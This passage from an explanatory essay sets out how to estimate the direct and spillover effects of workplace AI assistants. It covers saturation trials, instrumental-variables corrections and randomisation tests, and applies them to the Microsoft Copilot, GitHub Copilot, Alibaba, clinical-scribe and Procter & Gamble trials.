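The average γ is 1.5. Across the pooled teams, tickets rise by 0.5 and use rises by 30 percentage points on average, so the instrumental-variables estimate is 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67. The estimate is higher than the average γ because keen teams, where each extra offer changes use more, get too much weight.

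The solution is to compare teams that have the same share of compliers. Among keen teams the estimate is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, among reluctant teams it is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, and the average of the two is correct. DiTraglia and colleagues do this for every worker at once:

(average α, average γ) = E[Q⁻¹ × (1, D̄) × (1 − Z) × Y]

The factor 1 − Z keeps only workers without offers. Q is a two-by-two matrix containing the averages of 1 − Z, (1 − Z) × D̄ and (1 − Z) × D̄² among workers with the same team size and the same share of compliers among their coworkers. The analyst can calculate Q from the lottery odds. Multiplying by the inverse of Q has the same effect as fitting a separate line for each kind of team and averaging the lines.

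Similar calculations give the direct effect on compliers at each level of coworker use. They also give the spillover on compliers, both when they use the assistant themselves and when they don't, and the spillover on never-takers. A firm could therefore learn whether people who decline the assistant gain or lose when their coworkers use it.

The analyst must estimate the share of compliers from take-up among the coworkers who have offers. Sánchez-Becerra (2022) notes in *The Network Propensity Score* that this relies on large groups. If the true share is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five coworkers who have offers, and 7 points with 50. The method therefore suits departments and call centres better than teams of ten. The share can't be estimated in teams without offers, so the firm should include at least two saturations strictly between 0% and 100%,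 and more if it expects the spillover to follow a curve instead of a straight line.

The correction changed the estimate in the French job-placement trial, whose saturations ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. In a 2020 presentation, *Identifying Causal Effects in Experiments with Social Interactions and Non-compliance*, DiTraglia and colleagues estimated that moving from no participation among other job seekers to full participation would lower a non-participant's chance of long-term employment by 14 percentage points, with a standard error of 7. The ordinary instrumental-variables estimate was a fall of 6 points, with a standard error of 6. Only about 35% of the people offered the service took it up, so the estimate for full participation extrapolates far beyond the data. At 35% participation, the corrected estimate implies a fall of about 5 points. The published paper found that,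 for people willing to join the programme, the gains from joining offset the negative spillovers.

#### Networks without team boundaries

Some workplaces do not divide into separate teams. An engineer may review code for eight colleagues, each of whom works with a different set of people. Hoshino and Yanagi developed their method in *Causal Inference with Noncompliance and Unknown Interference* for a single network of this kind.

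The analyst chooses a summary of the offers around each worker, such as the share of the worker's contacts who have an offer, and compares workers with and without an offer who have the same value of that summary. Hoshino and Yanagi show that these ITT comparisons still measure causal effects of offers even if the summary leaves something out, such as the greater influence of one senior colleague. To estimate the effects of use on compliers, they adapt the restriction that Imai and colleagues use. Their standard errors are also valid only if influence fades with distance in the network.

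The method requires each worker's offer to be independent of everyone else's, so the firm should flip a coin for each worker rather than fix the number of offers per team. With coin flips, the share of a person's contacts who receive offers varies less when that person has more contacts. An engineer with eight contacts has a 14% chance that at most two of them receive offers, and the same chance that at least six do. With 30 contacts, the chance that no more than a quarter receive offers is only 0.3%. Where people have many contacts, the trial would therefore provide little evidence about very low or very high levels of access.

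### Whether coworkers' offers change take-up

The assumption that use depends only on a worker's own offer fits some programmes better than others. In the French trial, take-up among people with offers did not vary significantly with the saturation of their labour market (p = 0.62). This is plausible for a job-placement service, because people attend individually and may not discuss it with strangers looking for work in the same area.

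*Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020) reports the opposite for a job-readiness programme in Rwanda. Participation among people with offers was an estimated 27 percentage points higher when everybody else in their village had an offer than when nobody else did. The study found no evidence that the programme affected other villagers' outcomes, so neighbours seem to have affected each other's take-up but not results.

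AI assistants are probably more like the Rwandan programme, because coworkers see each other's work, swap prompts and share managers. The retirement-plan experiment and the Microsoft adoption data both fit this view, although only the experiment used random assignment. The assumption is most credible where people work alone, as Alibaba's remote agents did.

In a saturation trial, the firm can check this assumption directly by comparing take-up among workers with offers at low and high saturations. Detecting a rise in take-up from 50% to 60% with 80% power takes about 385 workers with offers at each saturation, or more if teammates tend to make the same choice. A small trial that finds no significant difference therefore provides little support for the assumption.

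If take-up does rise with saturation, matching teams by the share of offered workers who use the assistant no longer pairs similar teams. Suppose this share is 60% in one team at 25% saturation and in another at 75%. If moving from 25% to 75% saturation raises the share by 10 percentage points, the first team would have reached 70% at the higher saturation. Its workers are therefore keener to use the assistant than the second team's, but the analyst would treat the two teams as alike.

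Kim (2020), in *Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Network Interference and Noncompliance*, instead models how people influence each other's use. In this model, people use the treatment if its appeal to them, which depends on their own offer and on the share of their contacts they expect to use it, exceeds a private cost. Everyone's expectations must match what the others actually do on average. Applied to the support desk, the model has one equation for agents in pairs with two offers:

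s = Φ(0.42 × s)

Here s is the chance that an agent uses the assistant, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.42 is the strength of the partner's influence. The solution is s = 0.6. An agent with the only offer in the pair expects the partner not to use the assistant, so the chance is Φ(0) = 0.5. The model therefore reproduces both take-up rates in the example. After estimating the model, the analyst can use it to correct for people choosing whether to use the treatment.

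Kim applied the method to an experiment that offered households subsidies for mosquito nets. Households were more likely to buy a net when they expected more of their neighbours to do so. Among households whose neighbours bought none, buying a net raised the chance of buying another later by 36.9 percentage points. The effect fell almost to zero where all the neighbours bought one. An analysis that ignored neighbours would have put the average effect near zero.

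This flexibility requires strong assumptions. Everyone must know the whole network and who has an offer, and people's private costs must be unrelated to those of their contacts. The second assumption is doubtful at work, where people who like new software often end up on the same team.

### Testing for spillovers with few teams

Many firms have too few teams for the usual standard errors to be reliable. For this situation, Liu and colleagues developed tests that rely on the lottery itself. In an AI trial, the tests would apply to offers, so they would need no assumption about who uses the tool.

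The basic test checks whether coworkers' offers affect anyone who has no offer. Suppose there are six teams of five, and 60% of workers get offers in three teams and 20% in the other three. The analyst randomly picks two workers without offers from each team and averages their tickets. The team averages are 22.0, 21.5 and 21.0 at 60%, and 20.5, 20.0 and 19.5 at 20%, so the mean is 1.5 tickets higher in the 60% teams.

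If there are no spillovers, these workers would have had the same results whichever saturation their team received. The analyst can therefore swap the saturation labels between teams and recalculate the difference. There are 20 ways to give three of the six teams the 60% label, and only the actual one produces a difference as large as 1.5, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 5%. With two teams at each saturation, there would be only six arrangements, and the p-value could not fall below 1/6, or about 17%.

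Rerunning the whole lottery would be wrong, because some of the selected workers would then receive offers, and the hypothesis does not predict their results with an offer. Shuffling labels among individual workers is also wrong, because it would put teammates at different saturations, which the real lottery cannot do.

A second test checks whether every worker's spillover is at or below a chosen limit. If the limit is 0.5 tickets, the analyst subtracts 0.5 from the averages at 60% and repeats the swaps. Two of the 20 arrangements now give a difference at least as large as the actual one, so the p-value is 10%. The firm therefore cannot rule out that every spillover is 0.5 tickets or less. A significant result would show that at least one worker's spillover exceeds the limit, but the average might still be below it.

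Liu and colleagues also test whether results never fall as saturation rises, which a firm might want to know before extending access from half a team to all of it. In their test of the average spillover, gains for some workers can offset losses for others, but the p-values are reliable only with many teams.

In data from a trial in Malawi that offered cash transfers to different proportions of schoolgirls in different areas, none of the tests on girls without transfers was significant at the 5% level. In simulations based on that trial, a conventional regression with clustered standard errors could reject true limits on individual spillovers too often.

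All these tests assume that only the number of teammates with offers matters, and that teams do not affect each other. If one teammate's access matters much more than another's, or if workers share answers across teams, a significant result may reflect that instead of the spillover the firm meant to test.

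## What the AI trials so far can and cannot show

In the six-month Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, software logs recorded workers' use of the assistant and their working time. The trial gives a good estimate of a licence's effect on the person who holds it. It provides much weaker evidence about its effect on that person's coworkers, as do the smaller trials at other companies.

### The Copilot lottery

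A firm that randomised only the minimum of 50 licences could give the other 250 to any workers it chose. Across the 66 firms, 3,684 workers won the lottery and 3,453 lost.

The firms also chose which workers entered the lottery, some from a single department and others from many parts of the company. The smallest group had 68 workers and some had more than 500. Dillon and colleagues found no significant differences between lottery winners and losers in their email, meetings or documents before the trial. Two other firms signed up but never carried out the lottery, and five of the 66 participating firms left before the planned 24 weeks ended.

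Workers randomly offered Copilot used it in 41% of weeks on average, but firm averages ranged from 6.3% to 75%. A worker's firm explains 26% of the variation in use between workers, while time spent on email, meetings and documents before the trial explains only 12%. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management account for much of the difference between firms, but they had no data on either.

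A trial at a single firm could therefore mislead people about the tool. If each week of use saves the same amount of time everywhere, offering access would save about twelve times as much time at the firm with the highest use as at the firm with the lowest. A manager at the lowest-use firm might conclude that Copilot doesn't work, even though the staff had hardly tried it.

Some workers who lost the lottery got licences anyway, so the denominator of the Wald ratio is the winners' rate of use minus the losers' rate.

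### One email saving, several effects of use

In the version of May 2025, an offer cut email time by 1.29 hours a week, from 11.65 hours before the trial. Regular use, meaning use in at least half of the weeks, cut it by 3.56 hours. Dividing one figure by the other recovers the difference in regular use between winners and losers:

1.29 / 3.56 = 0.36

Assuming few of the workers who weren't offered Copilot became regular users, about 36% of those offered it did. Roughly 90% of those offered it used it at least once, so about 54% were light users.

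The estimate of 3.56 hours is correct for regular users only if light users saved no time. If each light user saved half an hour a week, regular users saved (1.29 − 0.54 × 0.5) / 0.36 = 2.8 hours. The same offers and email records can give several other estimates, depending on what counts as use.

| Definition of use | Difference in use | Email hours saved per week |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the lottery | 100% | 1.29 |
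| Any use during the trial | 90% | 1.4 |
| Share of weeks with any use | 41% | 3.1 |
| Use in at least half of the weeks | 36% | 3.56 |

The second and third rows assume that losers did not use Copilot. The third row gives the saving from using Copilot every week instead of never, if savings are proportional to the number of weeks of use.

Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* describes a version of the paper updated in 2026. In that version, 80% of the workers offered Copilot used it in the second half of the trial. These users spent about two fewer hours a week on email. Averaged over everyone offered Copilot, the reduction was about 1.4 hours.

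The estimated effect of an offer barely changed between the versions, while the estimated effect of use fell by 44%, from 3.6 hours to two, mostly because of the new definition. A reader who saw only those two headline figures might think that the benefit of Copilot had faded or that the first analysis contained a mistake.

Based on the revised figures, about a tenth of losers may also have used Copilot. The difference in use between winners and losers should be about 1.4 / 2 = 0.7, or 70 percentage points, which is 10 points below the winners' rate of use. Rounding alone could move the estimate for losers by several points in either direction.

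The new definition comes closer to an average effect for everyone who used Copilot, but about 10% of winners used it only in the first half. If these winners kept saving time in the second half, perhaps because they had used Copilot to reorganise their inboxes, the two-hour estimate is slightly too high.

#### Different users for different results

The May version also reports effects of regular use on meetings and documents, and the same division shows that these effects apply to different groups of people.

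| Result | Workers included | Difference in regular use |
|---|---|---|
| Email time | Those with email records | 36% |
| Meeting time | Those at firms that met on Microsoft Teams | 43% |
| Number of documents completed | Those who often wrote in Word | 46% |

Dillon and colleagues left ten firms out of the meeting results because those firms held their video meetings on other software. For the document results, they kept only workers who had written regularly in Word before the trial. Copilot works inside Word and the meeting software the other firms used, so it makes sense that a larger share of the remaining workers became regular users.

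Adding the email saving per regular user to the document saving per regular user therefore does not give the total benefit of Copilot. The same applies to the effects of an offer, because each is an average over the workers included in that estimate. To find the total benefit of licences for its staff, a firm would have to weight each result by the share of its workers who do that kind of work.

### What the Copilot logs count

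The lottery supports a causal claim about whatever the logs recorded. For email, they recorded the time between opening one message and the next. A session ended when the worker left the reading pane and opened no other email for 15 minutes. Copilot can summarise a chain of emails, so a worker might read the summary instead of opening each message. Lottery winners opened about 7 fewer emails a week, from an average of 158.

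If reading summaries takes time that the logs do not attribute to email, the true saving is smaller than 1.29 hours. The same problem affects the extra 1.44 hours a week of "concentration time", which Dillon and colleagues define as blocks of at least 30 minutes without email activity during the working day. Both results could come from the same change in how people read email, so they may not be two independent benefits.

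The trial also did not measure the quality of the work or how much of it people completed overall. Winners replied to about as many email conversations as losers, which suggests that they did not save time by ignoring colleagues. But their replies might have been longer or less clear, and so taken coworkers more time to read. That extra time would not appear in the winners' email records.

Workers offered Copilot attended 8% more meetings that had over eight people and lasted less than an hour, or 0.085 more a week. The increase came mainly in the first month, and Dillon and colleagues think the extra meetings were training sessions for the new tool. The result therefore probably reflects the offer more than the use of Copilot.

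If so, the exclusion restriction fails for this result, because a winner could attend the training without ever using Copilot. The instrumental-variables estimate of 0.19 extra meetings would then include the training's effect in the effect of regular use. The email estimate would have the same problem if trainers also taught general ways to manage an inbox.

Both winners and losers could use other AI tools. ChatGPT had been available for almost a year when the trial began, and *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* notes that most of the workers had access to such tools. The 1.29 hours is therefore the saving from adding Copilot to the AI tools people already had.

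### Coworkers with licences

Dillon and colleagues identified each worker's close coworkers from shared meetings, calls, emails, chats and documents. They divided each of the five measures by the firm's average and added the results, so a pair with average contact scored 5. Anyone who scored above 8 counted as a close coworker, up to 15 per worker. Workers had seven close coworkers on average, and the median worker had one with a Copilot licence, or 11.9% of the group.

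They then split the sample at that median and estimated the effect of an offer in each half.

| Result | Effect of an offer, more coworkers with licences | Effect of an offer, fewer coworkers with licences |
|---|---|---|
| Email hours per week | −1.43 | −1.16 |
| Hours per week in Teams meetings | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Hours from first edit to completion of a shared document | −54.4 | −18.2 |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. The largest gap, 36 hours for shared documents, could easily be due to chance, given standard errors of 17 and 25 hours.

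Part of the gap in email savings reflects higher take-up where more coworkers had licences. Dividing each effect of an offer by the matching effect of regular use gives regular use of 39% in that half of the sample and 34% in the half where fewer coworkers had them. This difference in take-up accounts for more than half of the extra 0.27 hours, but it is descriptive because the two halves contain different people.

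#### Why the split does not measure spillovers

Each column compares winners with losers who had similar access among their coworkers, so it estimates the effect of a worker's own offer at that level of coworker access. Neither column measures spillover, which is the effect of a coworker's licence.

Suppose that at the support desk, nobody's use of the tool depends on whether their partner was offered it. If a partner's use adds the same number of tickets for users and non-users, an agent's own offer adds 1.5 tickets whether or not the partner has one. This holds whether the partner's use adds 1 ticket, 10 tickets or none, so finding the same effect for agents with and without an offered partner is compatible with a spillover of any size. A difference between the two groups could show that one worker's use changes the gain from another's, which is a separate question from how large the spillover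 is.

Comparing workers who lost the draw and had many licensed coworkers with those who lost and had few would not reliably measure spillovers. The firms distributed many of those licences as they wished, and the two groups differed from the start. Before the trial, workers in the half with more licensed coworkers spent 5.8 hours a week in Teams meetings, compared with 4.6 hours in the other half, and replied to more email conversations. Any later difference in their results could come from the kind of jobs they had.

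The same caution applies to coworkers' influence on take-up. Within a firm, a winner whose close coworkers all had licences would use Copilot in an estimated 5.5 percentage points more weeks than a winner whose close coworkers had none. Having the median share of licensed coworkers, rather than none, would add only 0.65 points. This association is much weaker than the one in Microsoft's rollout of its coding agent, but Dillon and colleagues counted all coworkers with licences, including any who never used Copilot and so could not have influenced others by example.

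#### Too few users in each group

Even in the half with more access, only 37% of close coworkers had licences on average. If those with licences used Copilot as often as lottery winners did, about 15% of close coworkers used it in a typical week. A firm can therefore learn little from the trial about what happens when everyone has the tool.

The offer of a licence increased meeting time by an estimated 0.08 hours a week (95% interval from about zero to 0.17 hours), so giving one person a licence did not noticeably reduce that person's time in meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change how they handle email alone but need colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. They also mention a competing explanation, that better notes make meetings more useful, so people hold more of them, which offsets the time saved.

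Only a trial with high access could distinguish these explanations. Once most of a team has Copilot, meeting time should fall if coordination is the obstacle, but not if people find more use for meetings. There is a hint in the logs that shared use matters. At firms where use was high, a larger share of users used Copilot in meetings, and at firms where it was low, a larger share used it for email. But firms' rates of use were not randomised, and firms that depend on meetings may have more reason to adopt Copilot.

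The averages also don't show differences between firms. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, which covers 56 firms, found as many firms with a significant fall in meeting time as with a significant rise. Some of these results may be due to chance, since testing each firm separately produces some false positives in both directions. If they are real, Copilot affects meeting time in some firms, but the rises and falls cancel out in the pooled average.

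#### Using the lottery to find spillovers

The Copilot data may still contain a randomised comparison between coworkers. Firms chose who received many of the licences, but the lottery decided which of its entrants won. Some losers had exactly one close coworker in the lottery, and that coworker won or lost by chance. Comparing losers whose coworker won with losers in the same firm whose coworker lost gives the effect of a coworker's offer, whatever other licences the firm had handed out. The analyst should identify close coworkers from records made before the lottery.

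The comparison would be imprecise. In the main analysis, the effect on email time has a standard error of 0.19 hours. Even if every loser had one close coworker in the lottery, splitting the losers by whether that coworker won an offer would halve the size of the groups and raise the standard error to about 0.27 hours. A coworker's offer would then have to change email time by 0.27 × 2.8 = 0.76 hours a week to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is more than half the effect of a worker's own offer.

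According to one summary of the revised version, Dillon and colleagues detected no negative spillovers on coworkers. But each worker had so few users around them that this result would not rule out a modest loss, such as a few extra minutes a week spent reading longer emails. Such a loss could matter in a full rollout, where everyone would receive these emails from most of their colleagues.

### Software developers

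GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. MIT's business school describes trials of it at Microsoft, Accenture and a third, unnamed company. Microsoft randomly gave some developers access and withheld it from others for seven months, and Accenture did the same for four. The third company phased in access for everyone over two months, so there was only a short period when some developers had the tool and others did not.

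The researchers combined the three trials and estimated that using Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%. This is an instrumental-variables estimate in which a developer counts as a user from the first week of use onwards. Someone who tried Copilot once and gave up still counts as a user, so the 26% is an average over developers who kept using it and those who stopped.

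The later weeks are less informative because developers in the comparison group eventually received access too. If 40% of developers with an offer use the tool, and using it raises output by 26%, the two groups' output differs by 0.4 × 26 = 10.4% while the comparison group has no access. If 35% of the comparison group then start using it, the difference in use falls to 5 percentage points and the difference in output to 1.3%. The effect of use is estimated by dividing the difference in output by the difference in use, and dividing by 0.05 instead of 0.4 makes the estimate's standard error eight times as large. The researchers reduced this problem by giving more weight to periods in which the groups' use differed more.

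When the comparison group later gets the tool, it includes beginners, while the original group includes people with months of practice. A ratio estimated from those weeks mixes the gain from starting to use the tool with the gain from experience.

Mert Demirer, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that software is a good setting for such studies because most of a developer's output is measurable and recorded. But developers also review each other's code, so one person's recorded output can reduce another's. Suppose reviewing the extra code from Copilot users lowers every developer's output by 5%, whether or not they use Copilot. Where the lottery drew developers one by one, this loss would be the same in both groups and cancel out of the comparison. The estimate would still be 26%, but the net gain from giving everyone Copilot would be only about 21%.

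When a lottery draws whole teams, much of the review burden falls on the teams that have the tool, and the comparison would therefore be closer to the net gain. Pooling these trials with ones that draw individuals can combine two different quantities, so how each company ran its lottery matters as much as the number of developers.

METR randomised tasks instead of people, which removes differences between programmers from the comparison, but a programmer's tasks can affect each other. Someone who uses AI to understand part of a program on Monday may work faster on that part without AI on Tuesday. The comparison would then understate the benefit of AI.

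### Customer service and clinics

Alibaba's trial comes closest to the single-worker case, because the company randomised individual agents who worked apart from one another. Dividing the effect of an offer on customer ratings by the effect of use gives an implied usage rate of 0.042 / 0.184 = 23%. This is between the two averages that Ni and colleagues report, 21.5% across chats and 28.7% across agents' working days.

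The trial does not test for spillovers, and agents who work apart can still affect each other through customers. If an agent with the assistant solves a problem at the first attempt, the customer does not come back in a worse mood and reach a different agent. Agents without the assistant would then also receive better ratings, and the comparison would understate the benefit to the company. Records of repeat contacts would show whether this happened often enough to matter.

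Doctors work more closely with others. Randomised trials have also tested assistants that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. In one, the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two such tools or to neither for two months. Doctors who were given a tool chose when to use it.

| Tool | Share of visits in which doctors used it | Change in time spent writing notes, compared with doctors without a tool |
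|---|---|---|
| Nabla | 29.5% | −9.5% |
| Microsoft DAX Copilot | 33.5% | −1.7%, not statistically significant |

If Nabla saved time only in the visits where doctors used it, and those visits would otherwise have needed notes of average length, it cut writing time in those visits by 9.5 / 0.295 = 32%. The same calculation for DAX Copilot gives 5%. Doctors used DAX Copilot slightly more often, so low take-up does not explain the difference between the two estimates. The difference may still be due to chance, because both estimates have wide intervals.

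The 32% applies to visits that doctors selected. They may have turned the tool on for long conversations, where it saves the most time, or left it off when a patient objected to being recorded. If the tool were compulsory, doctors would also use it in visits where it might save less time.

A doctor's own writing time does not include the effect on the nurses and other doctors who later read the notes. A longer note could slow them down, and a more complete one could save them a phone call. To measure this, a clinic could record how long the next reader spends on each note, then compare notes by doctors who were offered the tool with notes by doctors who were not.

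### Working alone or in pairs

In a one-day trial run by Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, researchers randomly assigned 776 professionals to develop product ideas alone or with a partner, and with or without AI. Expert judges rated the quality of the ideas, which is reported here in standard deviations above that of ideas from people who worked alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
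|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In a pair | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Gain from a partner | 0.24 | 0.02 | |

AI helped people working alone about as much as a partner did, and perhaps more. It helped pairs less, and people with AI gained almost nothing on average from having a partner. This may be because AI and a colleague contribute some of the same things, such as knowledge from outside a person's speciality.

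In the pair framework, this was a both-or-neither lottery. No pair had one member with AI and one without, so the gain of 0.15 is the total effect of giving both members AI. The whole gain could come from one member's use.

Working alone with AI is also different from being the only user in a pair. Y(1,0) is the outcome for a worker who uses AI while their partner has none but is still there to ask, interrupt or correct. The 0.37 therefore can't replace the missing direct effect, and subtracting it from 0.39 doesn't give a spillover effect.

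Each pair produced a single idea, so there were no separate results for each member. Splitting the total effect into a direct effect and a spillover would require measuring each person's contribution and including some pairs in which only one member used AI. The exercise also lasted only a day, so people had little time to abandon the tool. This makes partial take-up less of a problem, but the exercise cannot show how a pair would divide its work after months with AI.

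### When the outcome is a relationship

The trial at the European technology services firm measured contact between colleagues. Employees with the assistant became more central in the firm's networks than employees without it. Effects on networks raise a problem that effects on tickets do not, because every new contact involves two people.

Suppose half of a firm's employees receive an assistant, and each of these employees starts working with two new colleagues, one who has the assistant and one who does not. Employees with the assistant gain an average of three contacts: two that they start and one that another user starts with them. Employees without it gain an average of one, so the difference between the groups is two.

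If everyone had the assistant and behaved the same way, each employee would start two contacts and receive two, for a gain of four. The comparison between employees measures only half of that gain. It would measure even less if users mainly sought out non-users, since both groups would then gain contacts at similar rates.

The opposite error is possible when people have time for only a fixed number of contacts. If users of the assistant replaced contacts with non-users by new ones among themselves, the non-users would lose contacts, and the difference between the groups would grow even though the network as a whole was no denser. To distinguish these cases, the firm needs some teams in which nobody has the assistant, and a count of contacts across each whole team.

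### The missing comparison

The Copilot lottery is the most promising of these trials for estimating how one person's AI access affects a coworker without it, because when two coworkers both entered, each one's offer was random. The other trials either did not randomise access within pairs or did not report results by a coworker's offer. No trial provides both Wald ratios, the direct effect and the spillover effect, for the same assistant and job.

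The registered trial *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* is due to finish in February 2027. Like the Procter & Gamble exercise, it can show whether AI helps teams more or less than individuals, but over a longer period. It will separate direct effects from spillovers only if some teams mix people with and without access and the researchers record each person's results.

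A firm that has already run a lottery for licences among people who work together need not wait for such a trial. It would need lists of entrants and winners, usage logs and pre-lottery contact records. It could then find pairs of close coworkers who both entered and sort them by whether neither, one or both won. Many firms will have too few such pairs for a precise estimate, but firms that used the same assistant could pool their data, as the 66 firms in the Copilot trial did to estimate the effect of a worker's own licence.
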